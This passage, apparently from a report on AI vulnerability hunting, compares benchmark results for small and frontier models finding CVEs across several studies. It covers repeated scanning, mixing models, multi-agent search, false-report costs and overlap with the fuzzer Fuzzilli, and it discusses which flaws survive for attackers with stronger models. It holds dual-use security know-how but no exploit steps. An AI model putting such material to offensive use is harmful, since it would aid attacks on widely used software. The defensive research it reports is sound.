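A weak model with p = 0.2 needs about four passes to match one pass of a stronger model with p = 0.6, and a weak model with p = 0.01 needs 92.

Real programs contain flaws with very different values of p, so the average is a poor guide to how many flaws repeated searches will find. For example, two programs with 100 flaws each could both have an average p of about 0.3. In the first, p is 0.3 for every flaw. In the second, p is 0.9 for 30 flaws, 0.1 for another 30 and 0.001 for the other 40.

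| Passes | Flaws found if all are equally hard | Flaws found if difficulty varies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 76 | 40 |
| 10 | 97 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 64 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 85 |

In the second program, the first pass finds nearly all the easy flaws and later passes mostly find them again. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives a similar example from 128 maths problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solves them 27% of the time on average. If the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them within ten tries. The success rates measured for each problem give only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

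Repeated sampling attracted wide interest in 2024, when *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) gave models up to 10,000 attempts at maths and programming problems. On a set of real software bugs, an open-weight DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The best system of the time fixed 43% with one attempt. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model fixed slightly more bugs than one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at about a fifth of the cost. But one family of older models solved none of the problems in a programming contest set, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

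*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why the share of solved problems keeps rising slowly over so many attempts. For any one problem, the chance of failing every time shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. But a test usually includes many problems with tiny success rates, and some of these are solved only after thousands of attempts. The last rows of the table show the same effect.

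Adding a second model does not always solve this. Iyengar found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B failed on largely the same maths problems, with a correlation of 0.80 between their success rates. A second model helps only if it does better than the first on the problems the first still fails.

### How HoF-Bench works

AISLE's founder had shown small models the isolated FreeBSD function in April. In July 2026, AISLE tried repetition and mixing on a larger set of real flaws. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) collects 95 CVEs that AISLE's AI system had found in eight open-source projects. Four are infrastructure projects written in C: the encryption libraries OpenSSL and GnuTLS, the download tool curl and the Apache web server. The others are web applications written in PHP or JavaScript. For each project, the researchers used a single older version that still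 contained all the selected flaws.

They then tested ten small models, five of them open-weight. For each CVE, a model received one to seven files, including the one with the flaw, but no description of the flaw. The scanner worked much like the one Fort had used on FreeBSD, except that the model wrote itself a briefing in only half the passes. In those passes, it could also search the rest of the project for particular names. The model could report up to five findings per pass, and after three rounds of review an arbiter accepted or rejected each one.

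A finding counted as a match only if it identified the same vulnerable code, root cause, attack condition and impact as the CVE. A larger model judged each finding against these criteria and was not given the name of the model that had produced it. Each small model made four passes with the briefing and four without.

| Model | Price per million input tokens | CVEs found in four passes with briefing | CVEs found in four passes without |
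|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 luna | $1.00 | 65 | 65 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.09 | 62 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | 58 | 57 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $1.50 | 56 | 53 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $0.04 | 52 | 48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | $0.14 | 50 | 49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.30 | 47 | 42 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | $0.20 | 46 | 47 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | $0.03 | 40 | 40 |
| Mistral Small 4 | $0.15 | 38 | 36 |

Each model found roughly 12 to 20 more CVEs in four passes than in one. On average, a single pass found 68% of the CVEs that the same model found in four.

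Each model nearly always recognises some of the flaws it finds and seldom recognises others. If a model had the same chance of finding every flaw within its reach, that chance would have to be about 67% per pass to produce the 68% figure, and only about a fifth of its finds would turn up in all four passes. In fact, 38% did. The gain from extra passes should therefore shrink quickly. Simecek and colleagues' statistical analysis also found that a model that misses a flaw once is more likely to miss it again than one would expect from the model's general strength and the flaw's general difficulty.

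### Mixing models

One pass from each of the four best models would be expected to find 68 CVEs in total, compared with 65 for four passes of GPT-5.6 luna. The difference is too small to mean much, especially as Simecek and colleagues chose the four models after seeing the results. Still, replacing three of luna's passes with passes from the other three models did not lower the expected total, even though those models are weaker than luna.

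Cost is a stronger reason to mix models. Twelve passes spread over three inexpensive models found 70 CVEs for $66, while luna's four passes cost $128. All forty passes with the briefing, four from each model, found 84 CVEs.

AISLE's full system found all 95 flaws, so we can treat it as an attacker with a stronger AI. If a defender had used only luna's four passes and fixed everything they found, 30 flaws would have been left for this attacker to find. Fixing everything found in all forty passes by the ten models would have left 11. For this set of flaws, using ten small models instead of one mattered more than which of the top few the defender chose.

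*Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* (2026), an earlier AISLE study, reported an even more favourable result for cheap models. It ran 50 models ten times each on 50 CVEs. Achieving at least an 80% chance of finding 45 of the 50 cost $41 with repeated scans by the strongest model, but less than $1 with a mixture of cheap ones. However, the study deliberately selected CVEs that models find on some runs and miss on others. Repeated scanning works best on such flaws, and the selection leaves out those that cheap models never find.

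### The eleven flaws that every model missed

Nine of the 11 flaws that survived all forty passes were in C code.

| Language | CVEs | Found by the median model | Found by the best model | Missed by all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 24 | 19.5 | 24 | 0 |
| PHP | 26 | 16.5 | 19 | 2 |
| C | 45 | 14 | 28 | 9 |

The gap remains among flaws of the same kind, so it isn't explained by the fact that C programs tend to have different kinds of flaws from web applications. Of the 95 CVEs, 37 concern logins or permissions, and these occur in all three languages. On average, 8.1 of the ten models found each such flaw in JavaScript, 5.8 in PHP and only 3.0 in C. Flaws in larger files were also harder to find, even when Simecek and colleagues compared only C code.

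They tentatively suggest that in a web application, the place where untrusted data enters is usually visible in the files the model receives. In C, the danger often depends on state built up across many function calls, and much of the evidence is in other files. The flaws that every model missed include subtle errors in how curl tracks certificate checks. The briefing helped a little, reducing the number of CVEs that every model missed from 16 to 11, so at least a few of the misses came from missing information.

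This pattern is a problem for defenders because a stronger model would have the most flaws left to find in C projects like OpenSSL and curl. A flaw in one of these projects affects far more computers than a flaw in a small web application.

### What HoF-Bench leaves open

Several features of the test make the small models look better than they would in a real scan. They were given the right files, a median of 911 lines of code, whereas a defender has to search the whole project. The CVEs were public, so some models may have seen them in training. AISLE's AI system had already found all 95 flaws, so the test leaves out flaws that this system could not find but a much stronger model might.

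AISLE sells its system and chose both the CVEs and the scanner. It has published the data so others can check its choices. The judge was an OpenAI model, and no person checked its verdicts. Five of the ten small models were also OpenAI models.

HoF-Bench's largest gap is that it didn't test any frontier models as detectors. It shows that many passes by small models find more flaws than a few passes do, but not how many passes would equal one by a model like Mythos Preview.

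In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) did include expensive models. They ran 24 combinations of model and tools twice each on a production system written in TypeScript, whose flaws were not public. The runs found 265 confirmed security flaws in total, including 38 that only one model found. The best combination, using the open-weight GLM-5.3, found 160 in its two runs. The cheaper GLM-5.3-Flash averaged 93.5 confirmed flaws per run at about five cents each. GPT-5.5 averaged 86.5 at $1.25 each, and Claude Opus 5 averaged 76.5 at $1.34.

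The expensive models had no lead on that system. But TypeScript is an extended form of JavaScript, the language in which the small models in HoF-Bench also did best, so it would be risky to expect the same result in an operating system kernel.

### When runs agree and when they don't

Repeated passes also change how much a defender can trust each report. The security company Snyk ran 300 scans for *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) to see whether a model reports the same flaws when it repeats a scan. It used ten small JavaScript applications, in which its own conventional scanner reports 44 flaws. Five configurations of Claude scanned each application five times, for 250 scans, and Snyk's scanner did the other 50.

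When a configuration of Claude found one of the 44 flaws, it usually found it in all five runs. This happened in 134 of 158 cases (85%), counting each configuration separately. The models also produced 161 findings that matched nothing on Snyk's list. Half of these appeared in only one run, and 22 appeared in all five.

A defender cannot reliably identify real flaws by keeping the reports that recur, because runs of similar models can all make the same mistake. In one of Snyk's examples, a function builds a database query from a user's input, but the function that should run the query only prints it. All 25 model runs reported a vulnerability that did not exist. In another application, all 25 runs reported a similar flaw that Snyk's scanner had missed, and this one was probably real.

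Snyk's 85% is much higher than the 38% of HoF-Bench finds that appeared in every pass. The applications were tiny, and a finding only had to name the right type of vulnerability to count as a match. Repeating the search adds little when flaws are this easy to find. In the largest application, which had under 400 lines of code, Claude Opus 4.6 on its high setting missed every path traversal flaw (a way to reach files outside the intended folder) on Snyk's list in all five runs. More passes would probably have missed them too. On real web software, by contrast, *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) found that no model gave consistent results across three identical runs.

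Wu, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, built a scanner that uses rules drawn from past CVEs to pick out suspicious places in code, which a model then judges one by one. To measure how much repeated runs can add when the list of places is fixed, they ran OpenAI's small gpt-5-mini ten times on the same 8,115 places in Pillow, an image library. Each run reported between 125 and 147 findings. Together the runs reported 243 distinct findings, of which 56 appeared in all ten.

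One run of gpt-5-mini reported 78% of the findings from one run of the much stronger GPT-5.5, and the ten runs together reported 97–99% of the findings of each of three stronger models. Repetition seems to have worked, but at $161 a run, the ten runs cost about $1,600, compared with $900 for one run of GPT-5.5. Five runs would have cost less than the GPT-5.5 run and reported about 208 findings to its 127, but nobody had confirmed that any of these were real.

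The version of Pillow they scanned also contained 21 vulnerabilities that its developers disclosed later. The rules failed to select 14 of these, and an automatic filter removed two more. Because gpt-5-mini never judged those 16, more runs would not have found them. A typical run found one of the remaining five, while ten runs together found four.

### Forty-five agents with a shared forum

A defender can let copies of a model cooperate instead of running them separately. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 45 copies of Mythos Preview looked for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Each copy had its own virtual machine, and all had the same instructions. They shared a forum, built tools for themselves and came to specialise in particular types of flaw. They also reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent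 decided which were new and valid.

The cooperating agents found 266 vulnerabilities while producing 27 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Agents working separately, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21 while producing 6.5 million. The cooperating agents therefore produced about 100,000 tokens per vulnerability, and the separate agents about 310,000.

Most of this difference comes from where the agents looked. Anthropic had sent the separate agents to the core directories of each project, while the group could search anywhere. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the core directories. Inside the core directories, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw. Cooperation seems to have helped mainly by letting the agents move to places where flaws were easier to find, which is also what an attacker would do.

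Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so the group missed nine of the 21 that the separate agents found, even though it used the same model and four times as many tokens. Geer's frog-counting method gives a rough idea of how many were left. If the group found about 133 flaws in the core directories, the estimated total for those directories is 133 × 21 / 12, or about 230, of which the two searches together had found about 140. The true total is probably higher, because copies of one model tend to miss the same flaws. The group was also still finding flaws at a roughly constant rate when the experiment ended, so even an attacker with the same model could have continued the search and found more.

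The same experiment suggests that having agents cooperate can't fully make up for using a weaker model. A cooperating group of Claude Opus 4.8 agents found 41 vulnerabilities, less than a sixth as many as the Mythos Preview group found with the same method. That is a large lead for Mythos Preview, unless the two groups used very different amounts of computing time.

Anthropic also warns that copies of a model behave much more alike than people do. When Anthropic asked 30 agents to build a game together, 18 of them independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. The training company PentesterLab (2026) concludes that a team of agents needs some source of disagreement, or it amounts to "30 copies of the same person". Mixing models from different companies is one way to provide it.

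### Checking costs more than searching

A defender can always run more passes, but each pass also produces false reports, which somebody has to separate from the real ones. To see how this limits repetition, take the program whose flaws vary in difficulty and suppose that each pass adds 20 new false reports.

| Passes | New real flaws | New false reports | Reports to check per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
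| First | 30 | 20 | Under 2 |
| 2nd to 4th | 10 | 60 | 7 |
| 5th to 10th | 10 | 120 | 13 |
| 11th to 100th | 14 | 1,800 | About 130 |

In practice, some false reports also recur across runs, so the last rows are probably too pessimistic. But Snyk's results suggest the same pattern. Claude found most of the listed flaws in every run or not at all, so most of the new reports in later runs matched nothing on Snyk's list. PentesterLab draws a similar lesson from a test by the security company Aikido, which ran ten models three times each on 32 recent vulnerabilities. Pooling each model's three runs found substantially more of the vulnerabilities for most models, but also left more findings to check.

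Models also spend most of their own effort on checking. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) analysed 300 bug hunts by a small Qwen model. Checking whether an attacker could really trigger a suspected flaw took 73.8% of the time, and checking one suspicion took 11 times as much effort as forming it. In an average hunt, the model formed 32 suspicions, began to check 24 and gave up on 63% of those, so it finished checking only about nine. In HoF-Bench, the repeated reviews also accounted for most of the cost. Even after those reviews, a defender would have had three or four distinct findings to examine for each CVE that a model rediscovered. Some of the other findings may have been real flaws, but nobody checked them.

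A stricter automatic check reduces the number of reports but also discards real flaws. Galea Curmi and Wilde had each model review its own reports, then examined what it had rejected. Of 1,232 rejected reports, 680 were correct. Some duplicated reports that the model had kept, but the models still lost about 10% of the real flaws they had found. Depending on the model, between 5.5% and 34.5% of the reports it kept were false or impossible to confirm.

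*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that on tasks with a single answer, if wrong answers sometimes pass the check, no number of attempts lets a weak model match a sufficiently strong one. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are right, and the check accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Then about 15% of the accepted answers are right, however many attempts the model makes. Adding more AI judges may not help, because they share blind spots. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of maths problems fooled at least six of eight judges.

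Bug hunting is more forgiving, because a defender can act on many reports instead of having to pick one. It could check every report and fix all the real flaws if the people and stronger models doing the checking had enough time. Wu and colleagues scanned 14 other projects and collected 2,933 findings. They tried to confirm 2,125 of these, mostly by running the program, and rejected 1,099. They had evidence from a running program for 644 and only an argument from the code for the remaining 382. The other 808 findings, most of them in FreeBSD, were still untested. Any real flaws among them would be as open to an attacker as flaws the scanner had missed.

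*Look Here, Then Decide* (De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed around this limit. It used a model with only about 4 billion parameters to search more than 4,000 C and C++ projects on three desktop-sized machines, but only to decide which suspicious functions to check first. The model scores a vulnerable function higher than a harmless one 73% of the time, but higher than its own repaired version only 56% of the time, little better than chance. Stronger AI agents and people then checked the functions and confirmed 187 memory errors. The small model saved effort on the search, but the system still depended on better models to establish which flaws were real.

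Reports of flaws are easiest to check when a program can do it, as AddressSanitizer does for memory errors. A defender can therefore run a weak model on C code very many times and automatically discard most false reports of memory errors. But HoF-Bench's small models found the smallest share of flaws in C code. They found a far larger share in web applications, but many of those flaws let people see or change things they shouldn't. Such flaws don't make the program crash, so they are harder to check automatically.

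## Eight models reviewing 265 flawed code changes

HoF-Bench tested only small models, so we can't use it to measure what a defender loses by scanning with the best model from a few months ago instead of today's best. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, came much closer to measuring this. They gave eight models the same 265 flawed changes to real programs. Two of the eight were successive OpenAI models released about three months apart.

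### How the test works

Their benchmark, SecPRBench, imitates the review that a code change gets before it becomes part of a program, which is when Buterin expects developers to catch most flaws. Each task uses a real change that introduced a vulnerability. Human developers accepted the change, and the project fixed the flaw between January 2025 and June 2026. The nine projects are written in C, C++ or Rust and include Firefox, OpenSSL, curl, FFmpeg and V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The median change altered 173 lines in four files.

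The model receives the changed lines, the developer's description of them and the whole repository as it stood after the change. It has up to an hour to read and search the code, with no web access, no version history and no hint about the flaw. It can then report any number of findings, including none.

To confirm that a change introduced its flaw, Yang and colleagues usually ran an input that triggers the flaw on the program before the change, after the change, and after a repair. The failure had to appear only in the second version. Automated checks like this settled 217 cases, and people judged the other 48. In seven of those 48, the change was a failed repair of an existing flaw.

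A finding counts only if it gives the right cause. One task comes from Wasmtime, which runs programs in a format called WebAssembly. These programs can define their own numbered tables and import others. The change made one function expect a table's position among the program's own tables, but an unchanged caller in another file still passed its position among all the tables. If the program imports any, the same number can refer to different tables under the two counts. A finding has to explain this mismatch, so a general warning about bounds at the same call doesn't count.

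Claude Opus 5.5 judged the findings, although it was also one of the eight models tested. It showed little sign of favouring itself. It changed only seven of the verdicts that an earlier judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had given on Opus 5.5's reports, raising four and lowering three. Yang and colleagues checked 25 cases where the two judges disagreed and sided with Opus 5.5 in 21.

| Model | Flaws found, of 265 | Recall | Estimated cost per change |
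|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 207 | 78.1% | $3.20 |
| GPT-6 sol | 202 | 76.2% | $0.60 |
| GLM-5.3 | 198 | 74.7% | $4.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 196 | 74.0% | $0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 157 | 59.2% | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 148 | 55.8% | $0.74 |
| GPT-6 luna | 147 | 55.5% | $0.02 |
| MiniMax M3 | 86 | 32.5% | $3.33 |

The differences among the top four models could be due to chance. One of the four, GLM-5.3, is an open-weight model, so on this task a defender who relied on free models was not behind. But GLM-5.3 took 21 minutes per change on average, while Opus 5.5 took under a minute and a half. The three OpenAI models ran in OpenAI's own coding tool, with a prompt that limited findings to the changed files. The other five ran in Anthropic's tool, with a prompt that asked for every plausible failure. Comparisons between OpenAI's models and the other five therefore reflect differences in the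 tools and prompts as well as in the models.

### Two generations from one company

GPT-5.6 sol and GPT-6 sol ran in the same tool, with the same prompt and reasoning setting. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) introduced GPT-5.6 sol as the company's flagship on 26 June. Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026) reported the release of GPT-6 sol on 22 September, 88 days later. GPT-6 sol was a mid-priced model, less capable than the new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, so an attacker with the best model on sale that month would probably have had a bigger lead than this comparison shows. OpenAI has since upgraded GPT-6 sol, and *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes the upgrade as nearly matching Astra in several kinds of work.

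GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 sol missed, and missed only four that GPT-5.6 sol found. Both models found another 144, and neither found the remaining 59.

If a defender reviewed all 265 changes with GPT-5.6 sol and fixed every flaw it found, an attacker who then ran GPT-6 sol on the same changes would find 58 unfixed flaws. If they swapped models, the attacker would find four.

| Defender's model | Attacker's model | Surviving flaws | If errors were independent | If the weaker model found only flaws that the stronger one also found |
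|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 sol | GPT-6 sol | 58 | 89 | 54 |
| GPT-6 sol | GPT-5.6 sol | 4 | 35 | 0 |

The figures for independent errors come from the surviving-flaws formula, assuming every flaw is equally hard to find. GPT-6 sol found 202 of the 265 flaws and GPT-5.6 sol missed 117, so the expected number that GPT-6 sol found and GPT-5.6 sol missed is 202 × 117 / 265, or about 89. The last column gives the figures for perfectly nested finds, and the real results are very close to them.

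If the defender keeps up, an attacker with a model three months older would find almost nothing new. A defender who falls behind is much more exposed, because the 58 survivors are 22% of all the flaws and 29% of those that GPT-6 sol could find. The three-month lead raised recall by 20 percentage points here, far more than the five-point rise that produced five extra finds in the worked examples.

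The two models' findings also overlapped far more than those of human researchers have. GPT-5.6 sol found 71% of the flaws that GPT-6 sol found, while outsiders in a year found and published perhaps 6% or 13% of the flaws a private group knew about. Much of that difference must come from the set-up, since both models reviewed only the changes that contained the flaws.

### How much of the gap is luck

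Each model reviewed each change only once, but that is enough to show that GPT-6 sol is better than GPT-5.6 sol. Of the 62 flaws that only one of the two found, GPT-6 sol found 58. If the models were equally good, a split that uneven would occur less than once in a trillion comparisons. The size of the gap is less certain, because GPT-5.6 sol might have found some of those 58 on a second try.

Galea Curmi and Wilde did repeat their runs on the TypeScript system. Depending on the model, one run found on average 68% to 91% of the flaws that two runs found together. If GPT-5.6 sol varied as much on SecPRBench, a second run would add 15 to 70 flaws to its 148. If it added 15, an attacker with only the defender's model would still miss most of the 58. If it added 70, that attacker could gain as many flaws from the second run as from the newer model, though not necessarily the same ones. Repeated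 runs of both models on these 265 changes would settle this and would cost only a few hundred dollars in model use.

Some of the gap also reflects how readily each model reports a possible flaw. GPT-5.6 sol reported nothing on 41 of the flawed changes and averaged 1.7 findings per change, while GPT-6 sol reported nothing on 14 and averaged 3.1. A defender might have caught some of the 58 by asking the older model to report more possible flaws. The choice of judge also mattered slightly. GPT-6 sol gained a net eight flaws when Opus 5.5 replaced Sonnet 4.6 as judge, more than any other model.

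GPT-6 sol might also have read about more of the flaws in training, because its knowledge ends on 20 April 2026, two months later than that of GPT-5.6 sol. But after adjusting for project and bug type, Yang and colleagues found that GPT-6 sol did no worse on flaws fixed after its cutoff than on those fixed earlier. GPT-5.6 sol did about seven points worse after its own cutoff, although the uncertainty range includes no difference.

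GPT-6 luna, which OpenAI released on the same day as GPT-6 sol, found 147 flaws, one fewer than the previous flagship, at about two cents per change instead of 74. The cost of reviewing all 265 changes at about the older flagship's level therefore fell from almost $200 to about $5 in three months. A defender can now afford to check far more code at that level, but would still miss the flaws that only the newest models find.

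### Where the stronger model gains

Models differ little on easy flaws, which at least six of the other seven models found. Every model except MiniMax M3 found at least 90% of these. The top four models found 48–57% of contested flaws, which only one to three of the others found. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 sol and GPT-6 luna found 10–19% of them, and MiniMax M3 found 5%. A benchmark made up mostly of easy flaws would have shown almost no lead for the top four.

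The recall that Yang and colleagues report for each type of bug gives these counts for the two OpenAI models:

| Type of bug | Number | Found by GPT-5.6 sol | Found by GPT-6 sol | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 125 | 87 | 103 | 16 |
| Logic error | 86 | 37 | 58 | 21 |
| Integer overflow | 44 | 20 | 35 | 15 |
| Concurrency | 10 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

Logic errors, where the program does the wrong thing without necessarily misusing memory, were harder for all eight models to find than memory-safety flaws. On average, the models found 51.5% of the logic errors and 73.1% of the memory-safety flaws. About a third of the logic errors are in V8, the hardest of the nine projects, but every model also did worse on logic errors in the other eight projects. Still, logic errors accounted for more of GPT-6 sol's net gain than any other type of flaw, so a better model can find some that weaker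 models miss.

Flaws spread over several files were also harder to find. The models found 69.6% of flaws that involved one file, but only 38.5% of those that involved five or more. The difference remained among changes of similar size, so size alone doesn't explain it. But Yang and colleagues found no clear link between how long a flaw had gone unfixed and whether a model found it. A flaw may survive for many years simply because nobody has checked the code with a good model.

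### Flaws that all the models missed

Grok 4.6, GPT-6 sol and GLM-5.3 together found 238 of the 265 flaws. If their errors had been independent, they would have missed three or four, but they missed 27. The other five models together found only four of those 27, even though they include Opus 5.5, which is about as good as any of the three. If a defender had fixed everything the first three models found, an attacker with all five of the others would have had only four flaws to use.

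A defender who used a single leading model would have been less safe. Grok 4.6 found 207 flaws, and GPT-6 sol and GLM-5.3 found another 31 between them, so at least one of those two found 16 or more that Grok 4.6 missed. An attacker who simply chose a different company's model could therefore have found 16 flaws that the defender missed, even if the defender used Grok 4.6, the highest-scoring model. Some of these finds may also be luck, since each model had only one run.

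All eight models missed the same 23 flaws. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been about 0.05. Thirteen of the 23 are logic errors, and nine are in V8. Nearly all of the 23 changes drew findings from at least four models. Yang and colleagues could not tell whether these flaws are just very difficult, whether similar training data led the models to make the same errors, or whether the judge was too strict.

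Other research gives some reason to expect models to share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer substantially more often if they are accurate models or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that mistakes grow more similar as models improve, even after allowing for their accuracy. If the same is true of bug hunting, a second strong model will add less and less to a defender's scan as models improve. It will also add less to an attack by someone whose AI is no stronger than the defender's, so a stronger AI will account for more of the surviving flaws that attackers find.

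The near-perfect nesting may be specific to two models from one company. *ExploitGym* (2026) tested whether models could turn known flaws into working attacks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both succeeded on 91 targets. Mythos Preview was clearly ahead, with another 56 that only it exploited, but GPT-5.5 succeeded on 26 that Mythos Preview did not. This is only a hint that a lagging attacker would do better with a model from a different company than the defender's, because the test measured exploiting known flaws rather than finding them.

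All 265 flaws had already been found by the middle of 2026, which makes the results look better for defenders. Flaws that nobody has found are probably harder to find on average, so today's models would miss a larger share of them. If those flaws resemble the contested ones more than the easy ones, a stronger model would have a bigger advantage on them than the overall recall figures suggest. Each task also pointed the models to a change that contained a flaw, so the results leave out most of any advantage a stronger model has in choosing where to look.

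### The right file but the wrong cause

In 68% of all misses, the model reported a problem in a file that held the flaw but gave a different cause. In another 22%, it opened such a file and reported nothing. In one task, a nine-line change to curl left a pointer to memory that curl frees when it closes a connection, so curl could later use that memory after freeing it. All eight models reported something in that file. Four said the memory was never freed, which is almost the opposite of the real problem, and the OpenAI models reported a logic bug on the same line.

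A careful defender might still find the real flaw while checking a wrong diagnosis. GPT-5.6 sol gave a wrong diagnosis in about 63 of its 117 misses, so a thorough team may leave fewer than the 58 surviving flaws. But a hurried developer might fix the supposed leak in curl and leave the real flaw in place.

A warning about the right file is also weak evidence of a flaw. The eight models reviewed a repaired version of every change too, and in 75% of those reviews they still reported something in a file that had held the flaw. Small models similarly found fault with FreeBSD's repaired function. Nobody checked whether some of the reports describe other real bugs, as they may, so SecPRBench gives no false-alarm rate. Correct diagnoses did seem to reflect some understanding. When a model's only finding on the flawed version was right, it reported nothing on the repaired version 44% of the time,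 compared with 16% when its only finding was wrong.

Many tests score only the location of a flaw or a verdict of "vulnerable", so they would have counted these misses as successes. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) introduced a similar benchmark in August, with 89 malicious changes and 50 harmless ones. It scores the verdict separately from the explanation. Yang and colleagues cite its finding that AI reviewers often block a bad change without identifying what is wrong with it. However, most of the benchmark's malicious changes were made by working backwards from a later fix, which directs attention to the repaired lines.

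### The same model in a different harness

Yang and colleagues also ran two of the models in harnesses built for security work. GPT-5.6 sol did worse in OpenAI's Codex Security, finding 126 flaws instead of 148 at about five times the cost. It missed 31 flaws that it had found without the harness, and on 21 of those it reported nothing. Leaving out uncertain findings saves developers' time on ordinary changes, but every change in this test had a flaw.

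With Anthropic's Defending Code harness, Opus 5.5 completed 260 of the 265 tasks and found 81.5% of the flaws in them, compared with 73.8% in the ordinary coding tool. It found 31 flaws with the harness that it missed with the ordinary tool, so a defender using the ordinary tool could have left those 31 for an attacker with the same model and the better harness. That is more than half as many as OpenAI's three-month lead accounted for. Chance probably explains some of the 31, since Opus 5.5 also missed 11 flaws with the harness that it found with the ordinary tool.

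The harness also found six of the flaws that all eight models had missed. It found all ten concurrency flaws, in which parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other, while no model had found more than six of those ten in its ordinary tool. The harness cost about ten times the typical amount per change and produced many more findings to read. For each of the six flaws that every model had missed, a defender would have had to pick out the correct explanation from between 14 and 32 findings.

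## Live bug hunts compared: what different tools found in the same code

Somebody had already found and fixed every flaw in those 265 changes. Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in the code that attackers search, so we can't directly measure what share of them a search finds. We can still compare what two searches find, and their findings have usually overlapped much less than the models' findings did in that benchmark.

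### A fuzzer and an AI on Chrome's JavaScript engine

Fuzzers feed a program random inputs and wait for a crash. Many also record which parts of the program each input reached, and make further changes to the inputs that reached somewhere new. V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, would almost always reject random characters as invalid code, so Google's fuzzer Fuzzilli generates valid JavaScript programs. Groß, Koch and colleagues (*FUZZILLI*, 2023) designed it to find flaws in the just-in-time compiler, which translates frequently used JavaScript into machine code while a page is running. The compiler makes assumptions about the data the code will handle, and a wrong assumption can let a web page corrupt memory.

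*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a median of 324 days for fuzzers to reveal a vulnerability in the projects that Google's OSS-Fuzz service tests continuously. *Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) explains that logic errors in mature code are especially difficult for fuzzers because triggering one often takes several steps of reasoning, and the fuzzer gets no distinctive sign that an input is getting closer. A language model can read the code and work out the steps.

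Google checks V8 for bugs with the fuzzer Fuzzilli and with Big Sleep, the AI agent that found the SQLite flaw in 2024. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares the two tools' results from April to September 2026. Both search newly added code. Fuzzilli runs continuously on many machines and usually starts on a change within a few hours, while Big Sleep reviews new changes once a day and writes a test case for each bug it finds.

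| What counts | Big Sleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 441 | 316 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without known duplicates | 45 | 37 |

The leading tool changes twice across the rows, depending on what one counts. Many of Big Sleep's early reports concerned configuration problems that were real but hardly affected security, and many of Fuzzilli's were probably duplicates. The two tools are roughly level in the last row, which is the fairest comparison. Groß gives no cost per bug because Google has not tuned either system for cost.

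The specific bugs the two tools reported overlapped by 25%, but Groß thinks this way of counting tends to underestimate the overlap. Google therefore also ran experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 and found that the tools could in theory overlap by roughly 60%.

One likely reason for the difference is that once engineers fix a flaw, other tools can no longer find it. If Big Sleep finds a flaw the day after a programmer adds it, and engineers fix it that week, Fuzzilli loses the chance to find it a month later, as it might have done. The flaw then looks like one that only the AI could find. Counts of how often humans rediscover flaws have the same problem.

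Matching reports of the same flaw is also hard, because the system that files both tools' reports recognises duplicates partly by where the program crashed, and one flaw can cause crashes in different places. In May it filed a Fuzzilli crash as a new bug and closed it the same day, most likely because the fix for another report had already removed the flaw. These problems should affect the 60% figure less, but it could be too high if Big Sleep's underlying model was trained on text about some of the older flaws.

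If Google had used only the fuzzer, Fuzzilli, an attacker with Big Sleep could have found many flaws that Google didn't know about. With overlap measured as a share of Big Sleep's 45 finds, 34 of them would have been new to Google at 25% overlap and 18 at 60%. With overlap measured as a share of all distinct finds, the numbers are 29 and 14. Fuzzilli is free to download, so if Google had used only Big Sleep, an attacker with no AI could have found between 6 and 10 of Fuzzilli's 37 flaws still unfixed, even at 60% overlap. Groß recommends using both kinds of tool.

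### Three models on three libraries

In November 2026, the security company Echo reported even less overlap between AI models. It ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.3 on three popular open-source libraries, two for Java and one for JavaScript. Echo's press release, in IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), says that only one of the 121 distinct potential issues appeared in all three models' results. Another 20 appeared in two models' results, and the other 100 in only one.

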